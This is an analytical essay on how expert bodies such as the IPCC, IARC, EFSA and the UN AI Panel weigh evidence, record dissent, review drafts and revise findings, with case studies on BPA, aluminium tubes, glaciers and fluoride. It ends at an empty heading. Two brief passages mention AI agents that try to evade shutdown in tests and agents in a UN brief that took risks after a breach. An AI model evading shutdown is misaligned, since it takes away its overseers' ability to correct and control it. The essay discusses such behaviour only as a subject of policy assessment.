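Experts who accept all of this still disagree about how strong the evidence should be before governments act. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that too high a standard leads governments to neglect some risks, because new or hard-to-measure harms leave less evidence than familiar ones and companies choose which of their own results to disclose. The three researchers also note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research partly to delay regulation. Casper and his colleagues think governments should first adopt rules that produce evidence, such as incident reporting and independent risk assessments.

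Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued the opposite in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They say a sound probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and AI catastrophe has neither. Without those, a forecast is just one person's judgement, and governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on that basis. This unreliability matters more when the possible harm is very large. With 8 billion people at stake, a 0.1% risk of extinction means 8 million expected deaths and a 0.001% risk means 80,000, yet nobody could show which estimate was right. A government that relied on such sums could spend heavily on an imagined disaster and neglect existing harms from fraud or faulty medical software.

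Casper and colleagues are right that missing evidence is a poor reason to dismiss a risk, particularly when companies hold the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that a probability estimated without evidence is unreliable. Both sides want governments to produce more evidence. A 2025 article in *Science* by Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and others called for more transparency from AI companies, monitoring of harms after release, and protection for outside researchers.

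A panel could probably give both sides most of what they want. Casper and colleagues would want it to list the severe outcomes that nobody has measured and say who holds the missing data, which it could do without recommending a law. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept an account of what tests and incidents have shown, along with short-term forecasts that people can later check. They would object to a headline probability of extinction, which the panel currently has no good way to produce.

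Casper and colleagues and the critics would be more likely to disagree about the summary. Casper and colleagues would have reason to want severe outcomes there, because few ministers read further. Critics would worry that a frightening paragraph would distract readers from everything else. The IPCC's 2021 arrangement seems a fair compromise. The panel would put the severe case in the summary, but apart from its main findings and with low confidence stated in the same sentence. It should also include the full spread of expert estimates, if it has them, and the observations that would make the danger look larger or smaller, both of which the IPCC left out. For loss of control, one such observation would be whether agents that try to evade shutdown in tests become more or less successful each year.

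## Recording disagreement among experts

When experts' estimates range from 0.1% to 40%, a government can see that they disagree but not who gave which estimate or why. To learn this, it needs minority views, which are disagreements that one or more members explain and the body records with the finding. Assessment bodies differ widely in whether they publish minority views and whose views qualify.

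### What the rules require

IARC does the most to present a single view. Its working groups aim for consensus, which IARC defines as broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity. When members can't agree, the chair may poll them to see how opinion divides. IARC publishes each volume as the work of the whole group, with no signed sections. It keeps the drafts private because they could mislead readers about a consensus that took a week to reach.

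IARC's 2006 rules required a working group whose members had significant differences of interpretation to summarise each interpretation, the reasoning behind it and how much support it had. The corresponding paragraph of the 2019 rules omits this requirement.

The older rule proved useful in 2011, when IARC put radio waves in Group 2B. A few members of the working group thought the human evidence was inadequate rather than limited, and the working group published their reasons. The main case-control studies were inconsistent, a large Danish study had found no increase in brain tumours, and glioma rates had not risen along with phone use. The last reason has held up well. But IARC didn't name the dissenters or say how many of the roughly thirty members disagreed.

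In its procedures, the IPCC (2013) tells lead authors to identify "disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support", along with the arguments for them. *IPCC Procedures* (2005), a post on Climate Audit, a blog known for criticising climate research, quotes another rule from the time, which said reports should describe "different (possibly controversial)" views, particularly those relevant to the policy debate.

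These rules cover disagreements in the scientific literature. They don't give an author who disagrees with a chapter the right to add a dissenting note. The authors also decide which views have "significant" support, so a dissenter depends on the people they disagree with to include their view.

The IPCC has a separate rule for disagreements that remain when its member governments meet to approve a report. Its governing principles require it to explain differing views and, on request, record them (IPCC 2013). Scientific differences go into the scientific document, and differences over policy or procedure go into the record of the meeting. An AI panel should also record the two separately, because a government's dislike of a finding is not evidence against it.

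The IPCC can be brief about disagreement. In 2013 it declined to give a best estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, although it had given one of about 3°C in 2007. It explained in a footnote to the summary that different lines of evidence gave different values. Readers had to look in the chapters to find out which evidence pointed to a higher figure.

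EFSA gives individual experts the strongest rights to record dissent. Under the European Union's general food law, EFSA's scientific panels decide by majority, and EFSA must record minority opinions and publish them with the majority's. One expert on a panel of about twenty can therefore have a disagreement published without anyone's permission.

### The aluminium tubes

American intelligence agencies have had a similar practice since the 1940s. A 1947 directive required national intelligence to have the agencies' agreement or carry "an agreed statement of substantial dissent". Officials call these dissents footnotes, though some fill a page or more.

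The best-known example dates from October 2002, when the US government was arguing that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. Part of the evidence was that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. In a National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, most agencies concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

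Two agencies disagreed to different degrees. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges but still believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the specialists' view and thought the tubes were more likely to be for artillery rockets. It also found no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to acquire nuclear weapons. After the invasion, American inspectors found no revived nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes had been for rockets.

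The estimate named both agencies and gave their reasons, so officials who read it could see that the experts on centrifuges were among the doubters. The government's public white paper that October said that most specialists thought the tubes were for enrichment but "some believe" they were for conventional weapons, without identifying the doubters. Few members of Congress read the full classified estimate before voting to authorise the war.

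Shortened versions of the report therefore need to include each dissenter's name and reasons. A 2004 reform made the head of American intelligence responsible for ensuring that differences in judgement are "fully considered and brought to the attention of policymakers", which is a stronger duty than printing a footnote.

### Bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) in some hard plastics and in the linings of food cans. In September 2010, EFSA kept its safe limit for BPA at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. One panel member agreed with the others that new animal studies were too weak to support a different limit, but thought the studies raised enough doubt to call the existing limit temporary. EFSA published this minority opinion. In January 2015, it cut the limit to 4 micrograms and labelled it temporary.

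In April 2023 EFSA cut the limit again, this time 20,000-fold, to 0.2 nanograms (a nanogram is a thousandth of a microgram). It reached this figure in four steps:

1. Mice exposed to BPA early in life had a higher proportion of T helper 17 cells, white blood cells that play a part in inflammation.
2. EFSA worked out the dose that produced a given increase in these cells and converted it to a human equivalent of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram a day.
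3. It divided this by 50. The 50 came from multiplying 2.5 for remaining differences between mice and people, 10 for differences among people, and 2 because EFSA thought it more likely than not that some other harm occurred at a lower dose.
4. The result was 0.16, which EFSA rounded to 0.2.

The European Medicines Agency, which has to consider BPA because some medicine packaging contains it, did not accept the change in the mice's cells as evidence of harm, because nobody had shown that it leads to disease. EFSA answered that such a change could lead to allergic lung inflammation and autoimmune disorders. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment also rejected EFSA's figure and calculated its own limit from effects on sperm in rodents.

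| Limit | Per kg of body weight a day | For a 70 kg adult |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2015 | 4 micrograms | 280 micrograms |
| German institute, 2023 | 0.2 micrograms | 14 micrograms |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 nanograms | 0.014 micrograms |

When EFSA and another EU agency disagree on a substantial scientific point, European food law requires them to resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document setting out the contested issues and the uncertainties in the data. A similar duty applies when EFSA disagrees with a national body. EFSA therefore published one joint document with the medicines agency and another with the German institute.

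Readers could learn from these documents, as they could not have from three competing press releases, that much of the dispute was about how early in a chain of biological events a regulator should count a change as harm. Another experiment confirming the change in white blood cells would therefore not have satisfied the medicines agency, though one that linked the change to disease might have. Deciding when a change counts as harm is partly a scientific question and partly a choice about how cautious to be.

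EFSA and the German institute also agreed to some extent about the limits. Neither defended the 2015 limit, and the German institute's new limit was 20 times lower. EFSA's 2015 estimates put an average adult's exposure at about 0.13 micrograms per kilogram a day, which was within the German limit but about 650 times EFSA's new one. The estimate for heavy consumers was nearly 0.4 micrograms, above both limits. These estimates were old, and the German institute wanted newer ones, but on these figures both limits gave a reason to reduce some people's exposure.

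The joint documents did not specify which limit governments should use, and they were too technical for most consumers. The European Commission still had to choose, and in December 2024 it followed EFSA and banned BPA from most materials that touch food.

### The case for one voice

Governments find it easier to act on an agreed finding. The essay in The Global Observatory calls global technical consensus a "necessary prerequisite" for any global commitment to protect people from AI's harms. That is probably too strong, since the Commission banned BPA without such a consensus. But ministers who want to delay can quote a dissent, which those who want to act then have to explain away.

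Companies can also exploit disagreement. In January 1954, American tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, telling readers there was "no agreement among the authorities" on the cause of lung cancer. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product". The companies only had to make the question look open, not prove that cigarettes were safe.

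When the US surgeon general, Luther Terry, formed a committee on smoking in 1962, he let the industry and several health organisations strike names from the list of candidates, and he left out anyone who had already taken a public position. The ten members reported unanimously in January 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Because the industry had helped to choose them, it could hardly call them biased. If one member had dissented, cigarette makers would probably have quoted that person for years.

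In *IARC Monographs Program and public health under siege by corporate interests*, Infante describes a similar campaign against IARC's findings on glyphosate and meat. The commentary appears on the website of a law firm that has represented people suing Monsanto. Infante accepts that challenges to scientific interpretations advance science, but wants experts without conflicts of interest to resolve them. That is a reason to keep companies' paid critics out of a working group, but not to silence a member who has no such conflict.

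### The case for visible dissent

The 1964 verdict carried weight because the ten members actually agreed. If a panel always reports consensus, even when its members disagree, readers can't tell a finding everyone accepts from one that took a week of bargaining.

Bargaining also tends to weaken the wording. Suppose nine members think an outcome has a 70% chance and the tenth thinks 20%. If all ten must accept the sentence, they may settle on "this outcome may occur", which fits both views but is of little use. With a minority note, the nine can write "likely (about 70%)" and the tenth can explain the lower figure. A minority note also helps when the lone member is more worried than the rest, because the others would otherwise negotiate the warning away.

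A dissent can also be an early warning. Readers of the 2010 minority opinion on BPA had more than four years' notice that the limit might not last. But people remember that dissent and the State Department's because later events supported them. Nobody seems to have counted the minority opinions that turned out to be wrong, so a government shouldn't assume that a lone dissenter is usually right.

The tobacco example is a weaker argument against signed minority views than it first appears. In 1954 the industry made a vague claim and named no authorities whose work readers could check. If a panel published signed dissents, a company could still quote two dissenters out of forty, but journalists could reply by citing the other thirty-eight members and the dissenters' own stated reasons. Few qualified members are likely to dissent where the evidence is as strong as it was on smoking, but qualified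 members would dissent on many questions about AI.

### Experiments on disagreement and trust

Numerical ranges caused little loss of trust in the experiments described earlier, but reports of disagreement seem to do more damage. In a 2020 review of experiments on uncertainty in science communication, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects on audiences, whereas ranges and error margins had neutral or positive ones. In 2014 Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported that even modest dissent among scientists lowered Americans' support for environmental policy in a survey experiment.

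The layout of a report can also affect how divided the experts seem. Derek Koehler told people how many experts were on each side of various questions, and let some of them also read a comment from each side. Those who read the comments found it harder to tell a lopsided split from an even one, although they had seen the numbers. A panel that prints one paragraph for thirty-eight members and another for two could therefore mislead readers even if both paragraphs are accurate.

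Presenting experts as united also gives little protection against claims that they disagree. In a 2017 study of 2,167 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. This raised participants' estimates of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. When people also saw a petition claiming that thousands of scientists disagreed, almost the whole gain disappeared. A short warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about two-thirds.

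These experiments mostly tested brief messages on the general public. Civil servants who read a full assessment may react differently. Lower trust is also the right response when experts are divided, so a panel shouldn't treat every fall in trust as harmful. It should give the number of members on each side and explain why the dissenting arguments did not persuade the majority.

### One dissenter in the AI Safety Report

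The chair of the AI Safety Report has the final say on its wording, but the UK government's 2024 rules require the chair to seek consensus first among the advisers whom governments nominate. If any of these advisers still object to the near-final version, they can have a note printed in the report, but the rules don't give this option to the scientists who write the report or to its senior advisers. The UK government's web page on these procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), still described the option after an update in July 2025.

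The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, records dissent on a page headed "Differing views", which has two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. In the first, he objected that the tone was excessively negative and could suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did. In the second, he asked future editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the information people receive, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

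These comments on tone and coverage are reasonable, but neither disputes a finding, so a reader who agrees with Seoighe can't tell which sentence to distrust or by how much.

It is also hard to believe that only one of some thirty advisers still had an objection. The contributors wrote jointly that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". They did describe some divisions among experts, such as between those who think a slowdown in AI progress is by far the most likely course and those who think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. They also traced many disputes about severe risks to different expectations of how fast AI will improve and how well society will respond. This is useful because it suggests which evidence could narrow those disputes.

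The interim report doesn't show what each of its experts thought of its findings. Stephen Casper, one of its writers, and Arvind Narayanan, one of its senior advisers, later took opposing positions on how much evidence governments should demand before they act, but readers can't tell from the report whether the two disagreed about any of its findings. According to its disclaimer, the report doesn't represent the views of the chair or of any particular contributor, so readers can't assume that any of the 75 experts it lists endorses a particular sentence.

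### "Broad consensus" at the UN

The UN Panel says its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. In its *Preliminary Report*, the forty members describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous". No member is expected to endorse every point, but this disclaimer could mean that one member rejected a sentence or that fifteen rejected a chapter.

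The Panel does report some disagreements in the literature. It explains that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity diverge because they rest on different assumptions about how widely people will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create, so a finance ministry can look for data on both. On elections, the Panel writes that some experts associate recent incidents with AI-enabled interference and others contest this. A reader learns much less from that, because the Panel doesn't say which incidents each side has in mind or what evidence they disagree about.

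Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel has smoothed over disagreement, which they consider normal among forty experts from different disciplines and regions. They want the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus, explain how it handles minority positions, and present competing views with the basis for each. These requests are modest, and the Panel would find it hard to justify refusing them.

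Their call for published records of deliberation is harder to accept. Experts who expect the public to read every remark may keep defending a position they would otherwise have dropped. The IPCC offers a better model. After it accepts a report, it publishes the drafts that went out for review, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies, but not a transcript of the authors' discussions.

The resolution that founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not prevent the Panel from recording dissent. The UN General Assembly told members to elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. It also let them set up working groups. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the co-chairs and vice-chairs must now write the Panel's working rules. The Panel's public FAQ has no entry on how members settle disagreements.

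The European Union was more specific about the scientific panel that helps enforce its AI Act. *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires the panel to adopt rules on voting, including a "silence procedure", in which a text usually passes unless someone objects before a deadline. This saves time, but it counts a member who never read the draft as a supporter. A panel that wants to know how far its members agree should ask each of them to respond.

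### The Oxford proposal

Before the General Assembly created the UN Panel, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a design with votes and footnotes. The three researchers, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and other institutions, proposed three levels:

- Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 specialists, would write reports on their subjects.
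- A committee of 15 to 20 independent experts would combine these into an annual report, which it would adopt by consensus.
- A council of 40 member states would approve the annual report, by a two-thirds majority if it couldn't reach consensus.

Under the system that Morse and colleagues propose, any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, much as a country can attach a reservation to a treaty. The council could change the experts' wording only if two-thirds of its members agreed, so no single state could hold up the report. Morse and colleagues argue that a panel reporting every year doesn't have time for the consensus that the IPCC seeks among governments.

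The proposal's weakness is its limit on who may dissent. States could add footnotes, and so could separate councils representing industry and civil society if their members were unanimous, but the proposal mentions no footnote for individual scientists. Twenty-seven of the forty states could rewrite a scientific finding, and the experts who wrote it would have no stated way to tell readers that they disagreed with the new version. A minister might also mistake a diplomatic objection in a state's footnote for a scientific one.

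The researchers partly make up for this by asking the experts to include "all credible positions" in their reports. That would help preserve disagreements before any government saw the text. But the experts writing the report would also decide which positions are credible, just as the IPCC's report writers decide what counts as "significant" support.

The General Assembly didn't create a council of states, so the UN Panel could borrow the voting rule and let its scientists write the footnotes. If all forty members voted, 27 could settle a finding and up to 13 could dissent. The Panel should publish the count each time, because 38 to 2 and 27 to 13 both meet the threshold but show very different levels of agreement. It should also report how many of the members who work on the subject were on each side, because the few people who know a technology best may be in the minority, as they were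 in the case of the aluminium tubes.

### Tests for a useful minority view

A minority view is most useful if it has named authors, disputes a specific finding, gives the evidence it relies on, and says what would change the authors' minds. Few past dissents do all four:

| Dissent | Named authors | Specific finding | Evidence given | What would change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department on the tubes, 2002 | Agency only | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
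| IARC members on radio waves, 2011 | No | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Ciarán Seoighe on the AI interim report, 2024 | Yes | No | No | Not stated |

Naming a dissenter lets readers check that person's expertise and interests. It also discourages careless objections, since dissenters will have to defend them later. Some members may fear trouble with their employer or home government if they are named. The UN Panel could let these members withhold their names, provided that it publishes how many did so and whether any has a financial interest in the question.

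A note of dissent about a specific finding lets readers see how much of the report is in dispute. General complaints about tone belong in comments on a draft, when the authors can still act on them. If the note also states the evidence behind the dissent, readers can see whether the two sides rely on different studies or interpret the same ones differently, as EFSA and the medicines agency did with the evidence from mice.

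The last test is whether dissenters can describe a result that would settle their objection. Assessment bodies neglect this test more than the others, and it may matter most in AI because new evidence arrives so quickly. It also helps to expose manufactured doubt, since a scientist with an honest objection can usually describe such a result, while a company that profits from delay would prefer not to. Members of the majority should also have to say what result would settle the disagreement.

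On the fall in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, a minority note might read like this (the members, their argument and the vote are invented):

> Members A and B do not accept the finding that AI caused most of this fall. Thirty-four members support it and four abstained. A and B rely on job advertisements, which began to decline before most employers used AI, and think higher interest rates explain more of the change. They would accept the finding if payroll records showed a clearly larger fall at firms that adopted AI than at similar firms that did not. The majority replies that the fall is concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI, which interest rates alone would not explain. It would withdraw the finding if employment recovered in those occupations while their use of AI kept rising.

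## Reviewing, approving and revising a report

Once a body has drafted a finding and its minority note, outsiders need to check the draft for mistakes and someone has to approve it. Later, the body must decide when new evidence is strong enough to change the finding. The IPCC has the most elaborate procedure for reviewing and approving reports, yet in 2007 it published a badly wrong date for the loss of the Himalayan glaciers.

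### How the IPCC checks a draft

The IPCC normally reviews a report in three rounds:

1. Experts comment on the first draft, usually for eight weeks.
2. Governments and experts comment on a revised draft for at least eight weeks.
3. Governments comment in writing on the final draft of the summary before they meet to approve it.

Any specialist can sign up as a reviewer. The 2021 report on physical science had 234 authors and received 78,007 comments, about 333 for each author. Each chapter therefore has two to four review editors, who may not write or review that chapter. They make sure the authors deal properly with every substantive comment. According to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), review editors also advise authors on contentious issues and check that the text reflects genuine controversies.

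Governments approve the summary line by line, with authors in the room. They only "accept" the chapters, which means they agree that the whole is comprehensive, objective and balanced without having debated the wording. Approval requires consensus, so one government can hold up a sentence, though the authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters.

### What approval buys and what it costs

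Governments find it hard to disown a report after accepting its summary word by word. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) note in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that countries don't usually question the agreed summary in UN climate negotiations.

Governments can still decline to act on a report after approving its summary. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped the UN climate talks from "welcoming" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, although governments had approved its summary two months earlier. The four countries would only agree to "note" it. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC.

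Government approval takes time and can weaken a report's wording. In April 2007 governments met in Brussels to approve the summary of the IPCC's report on the effects of climate change. The draft expressed "very high confidence" that regional climate change was already affecting many natural systems. China and Saudi Arabia wanted "high confidence", and the authors objected. The governments eventually agreed on a sentence with no confidence level.

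Readers lost the grade because of a disagreement over "high" versus "very high" confidence, which differ by roughly one chance in ten on the IPCC's 2007 scale. The published sentence says that observations "show" the effects, which may sound firmer than the draft, but nobody reading the summary could tell how sure the authors were.

Governments can also remove material. In 2014 they cut a summary's graphs of emissions grouped by countries' income, though the graphs stayed in the underlying report. Readers are unlikely to notice this softening because every remaining sentence is true.

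### The Himalayan glaciers

The chapter on Asia in the same 2007 report rated the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 or sooner as "very high". The chapter cited a report by WWF, the conservation group, which had taken the date from a 1999 magazine article based on one glaciologist's comments. A 1996 report for UNESCO had projected that the world's glaciers outside the polar regions would shrink severely by 2350, so someone may have miscopied 2350 as 2035.

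Simple arithmetic should have raised doubts. Most Himalayan glaciers were thinning by less than a metre a year, and even at a metre a year, a glacier 100 metres thick would last a century. During the review, Japan's government asked how certain the claim was. The authors replied that they had made appropriate revisions, but the date stayed in. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist, later said he had warned of the mistake in 2006, too late for anyone to act on it.

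The error became widely known only in late 2009, when glaciologists and journalists traced the date to its source. By then, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, had dismissed a much less alarming Indian government paper on the glaciers as "voodoo science". On 20 January 2010, the IPCC admitted that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence.

Line-by-line approval could not have caught this mistake, because the date was not in the summary but in a chapter that governments had only accepted as a whole. A ban on sources without peer review would have kept out the WWF report, but it would also exclude much of the best evidence on AI. The UK government's rules for the AI Safety Report accept that some sources will not be peer reviewed because the field moves so fast. Reviewers of an AI report should therefore trace every important number to whoever first measured or estimated it.

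### The 2010 audit

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, a body created by the world's science academies, to audit the IPCC. The council reported that August. It judged that the IPCC's process had worked well overall, but found several weaknesses:

- Reviewers had sent in about 90,000 comments on the 2007 assessment, and authors short of time could miss the important ones.
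- Review editors did not always use their authority.
- Authors did not consistently flag sources without peer review.
- The IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy and nobody able to act quickly between its annual meetings.
- Some authors had expressed high confidence in claims with little evidence, such as that crop yields in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020.
- Other authors had attached high confidence to statements so vague that hardly anything could refute them.

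The last finding is the most relevant to AI. A panel could truthfully express very high confidence that AI will affect employment, but a minister would learn nothing from this, since almost any future would make it true. Reviewers should ask what observation would prove a sentence wrong, and send the sentence back if the authors can't name one.

The council recommended that review editors write a short summary of the most significant comments soon after each review closes. Authors would then answer those points in detail, deal briefly with other substantive comments and ignore purely editorial ones. Japan's question about the glaciers would probably have been in such a summary. IPCC (2011) accepted new guidance for review editors, raised their maximum number to four per chapter and confirmed that any expert could sign up to review. It did not settle whether reviewers should be anonymous.

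The IPCC also set up an executive committee and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, the 2010 guidance on confidence and a procedure for correcting errors. According to IPCC (2012), the panel completed the reforms at its June 2012 meeting, 27 months after the request for the audit. The error procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. It doesn't allow updates based on new research, so a grade that was correct when published but is now outdated stays in place until the next report.

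### Five years of review for fluoride

The US National Toxicology Program (NTP) had much tougher outside reviewers. In 2019 it drafted a report calling fluoride a "presumed" hazard to children's mental development, one step below "known", and asked the US National Academies to review it. In March 2020 their committee said that the NTP had not adequately supported this conclusion, but that it might still be correct. The NTP revised the draft and kept the classification. The committee sent it back again in February 2021, and asked the NTP to make clear that the report could not settle whether the levels used in fluoridated water were safe.

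The NTP then dropped the hazard classification. It was ready to publish the report in May 2022, but other federal health agencies objected and senior officials held it back for another round of review. The report appeared in August 2024. The NTP concluded with moderate confidence that higher fluoride exposure, such as drinking water with more than 1.5 milligrams per litre, is associated with lower IQ in children. Of the 19 studies the NTP rated high quality, 18 found such an association. The NTP judged the data insufficient to determine whether the association holds at 0.7 milligrams per litre, the level the United States recommends for tap water.

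The academies improved the report. A parent who read "presumed hazard" in 2019 could reasonably have thought it applied to ordinary tap water, whereas the 2024 wording specifies a fluoride level. The academies' objections were also public and specific, so the NTP could answer them. The agencies' objections in 2022 became public mainly through a lawsuit, and outsiders could not judge at the time whether the reasons for the delay were scientific or political. An AI panel should publish every request to delay a report and name the office that made it.

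Five years is far too long for AI. Careful wording also doesn't stop people from using a finding beyond its stated limits. In September 2024 a federal judge relied partly on the NTP's report in ruling that water with 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre posed an unreasonable risk. The judge reasoned that regulators normally want a wide margin between a harmful level and the level people consume, and 1.5 is only about twice 0.7. The NTP had rightly left that judgement about caution to others.

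### Coffee

In 1991 IARC put coffee in Group 2B because of limited evidence that it caused bladder cancer. In May 2016 a new working group of 23 scientists reviewed more than 1,000 studies and moved it to Group 3, "not classifiable". Heavy coffee drinkers were often also heavy smokers, and smoking causes bladder cancer. Studies that controlled better for smoking showed no consistent link with coffee. The group also found evidence that coffee does not cause several other cancers, and that it may lower the risk of cancers of the liver and the lining of the womb.

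The same meeting put very hot drinks, above about 65°C, in Group 2A because of a link with cancer of the oesophagus. Some newspapers reported on the same day that coffee was cleared and that hot coffee might cause cancer. Both reports were fair, because the second was about the drink's temperature.

IARC was right to reclassify coffee, but the "possibly carcinogenic" label had stood for 25 years. IARC's classifications have no expiry date, and it re-examines an agent when its advisers make that agent a priority and a working group has time. This is tolerable for coffee, which hardly changes, but a finding about AI left unchecked for even two years would probably describe models that few people still used.

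### From seven years to a few months

The Council on Foreign Relations compares the AI panel's timetable with those of the older bodies:

| Publication | Usual interval or time taken | Review from outside the writing group |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC assessment | 6 to 7 years | Experts and governments, then line-by-line approval of the summary |
| IPBES assessment | About 3 years | Experts and governments, then line-by-line approval of the summary |
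| UN Panel annual report | 1 year | No published rule |
| UN Panel thematic brief | As needed | No published rule, and less scrutiny than the annual report |

The UN Panel's first brief appeared on 21 September 2026, about two months after the breach of Hugging Face. This speed was valuable because governments were already discussing the incident, but it meant that criticism came after publication. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the brief treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. They also pointed out that the brief describes words such as "goal" and "try" as only shorthand for observable behaviour, yet says that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group.

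A two-week review could catch problems like the one they raise about motive. The Panel could have described what the agents did and quoted what they wrote, without saying that the agents were willing. The complaint about emphasis is harder to settle, since a failure can involve both a badly behaved model and a careless company, but a review editor would at least have made the Panel answer it before publication.

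The International AI Safety Report has tried a middle course by issuing two short "key updates", in October and November 2025, before its second full edition. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had suggested something similar for the UN, with working groups publishing preliminary drafts that become final after a wider committee of experts is consulted. Governments would get the evidence early, but journalists might report the preliminary drafts as final.

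### The UN Panel's missing rules

The UN resolution that created the Panel left its procedures open because governments could not agree on them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel's administration and governance, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for governments to influence the Panel. Nearly everyone agreed that technology companies should be kept out, and governments also wanted UN offices to give only administrative and logistical help.

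Current arrangements already depart slightly from the last of these wishes. The FAQ of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the secretariat may also provide "other substantive support" if the Panel asks for it. This support could be as harmless as collecting references, but the Panel should say which parts of a report UN staff helped to write. Tucker and colleagues had already called for a firewall in July, because the UN office that coordinates the secretariat has its own policy mandate.

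UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records what the co-chairs told the General Assembly on 19 June about how the Panel worked. Members chose among seven working groups, and each group could read the others' drafts and attend their meetings. The whole Panel met weekly. After a retreat in Madrid in April, volunteers from each working group formed a small team to make urgent editorial decisions.

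This gave members many chances to correct one another, which is useful when economists and computer scientists write a report together. But all the readers were members working to the same deadline. Yoshua Bengio said the Panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts.

Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This helps explain the report's tone, but a government still can't tell how much more concern the members would express on their own. A consensus may not always understate danger, since members who doubt a risk also have to compromise.

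Governments evidently still want different things from the Panel. The European Union's delegate asked how the Panel settles scientific disagreements, how its reports would show them, and whether it could produce rapid assessments between annual reports. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc and China, asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", though the Panel's mandate forbids it to prescribe policy.

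The Panel does not appear to have published rules of procedure since then. The United Nations version of the *Preliminary Report*, which came out 12 days after the briefing, promises progressive updates and "a commitment to revision" but doesn't specify what would prompt a change. The FAQ describes no procedure for outside review or corrections. In October, Tucker and colleagues still complained of the Panel's "structural opacity". By contrast, the regulation governing the EU's own AI panel requires it to adopt rules by a simple majority and review them at least every two years.

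The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the Dialogue's dates as 3–4 May 2027. Governments are supposed to agree on priorities for international AI governance in time for a UN review that September, so they will have more reason than last year to dispute the Panel's wording. Early December is about 21 weeks before the Dialogue. The IPCC's two shortest normal reviews, of six and eight weeks, would take 14 of them. One open review of four weeks, followed by three weeks of revision, looks feasible.

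The Panel is probably better off without line-by-line approval by governments. Governments that couldn't agree on the Panel's rules would be unlikely to agree on the wording of its report, and an annual schedule leaves no time for a long deadlock. Without such approval, however, a government can disown the findings more easily, as the United States may well do. The Panel could partly offset this by inviting governments to comment in writing on a draft and publishing its replies. A government that had pointed out no error would then be less convincing if it later called the report unsound. The United Nations University (2025) likewise advises such bodies to stay independent while making their findings directly usable in decisions.

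### A chemicals panel and a conference

The UN has recently tried the opposite design for chemicals. Governments agreed in March 2022 to create a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, but did not settle its founding document until June 2025. Like the IPCC, it has a plenary of member governments that decides its work programme and rules. Governments will find it harder to disown its findings, but after three years of negotiation they had not received any. The AI Panel went from its founding resolution to a report in ten months. Because AI changes so quickly, reporting first and setting the rules later seems better, as long as the rules are eventually set.

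Bommasani would rely on scientists instead of governments. He treats forming a consensus as a separate task from summarising evidence, which the AI Safety Report already does. When he wrote, before the UN Panel existed, he thought nobody was forming a consensus. He wants the NeurIPS conference to do it because the conference is widely respected, drew more than 16,000 people in 2024 and already reviews papers through an open online system. He acknowledges that the AI industry helps fund the conference and supplies many of its participants, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this.

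I doubt that NeurIPS could replace a panel. Its participants know how AI models work, but many questions about AI concern payrolls, elections or epidemics, and no government has promised to listen to the conference. But it would be an excellent place to find reviewers. If only 1% of the 2024 participants agreed to help, the Panel would have 160 reviewers, four for each member.

### When to reopen a finding

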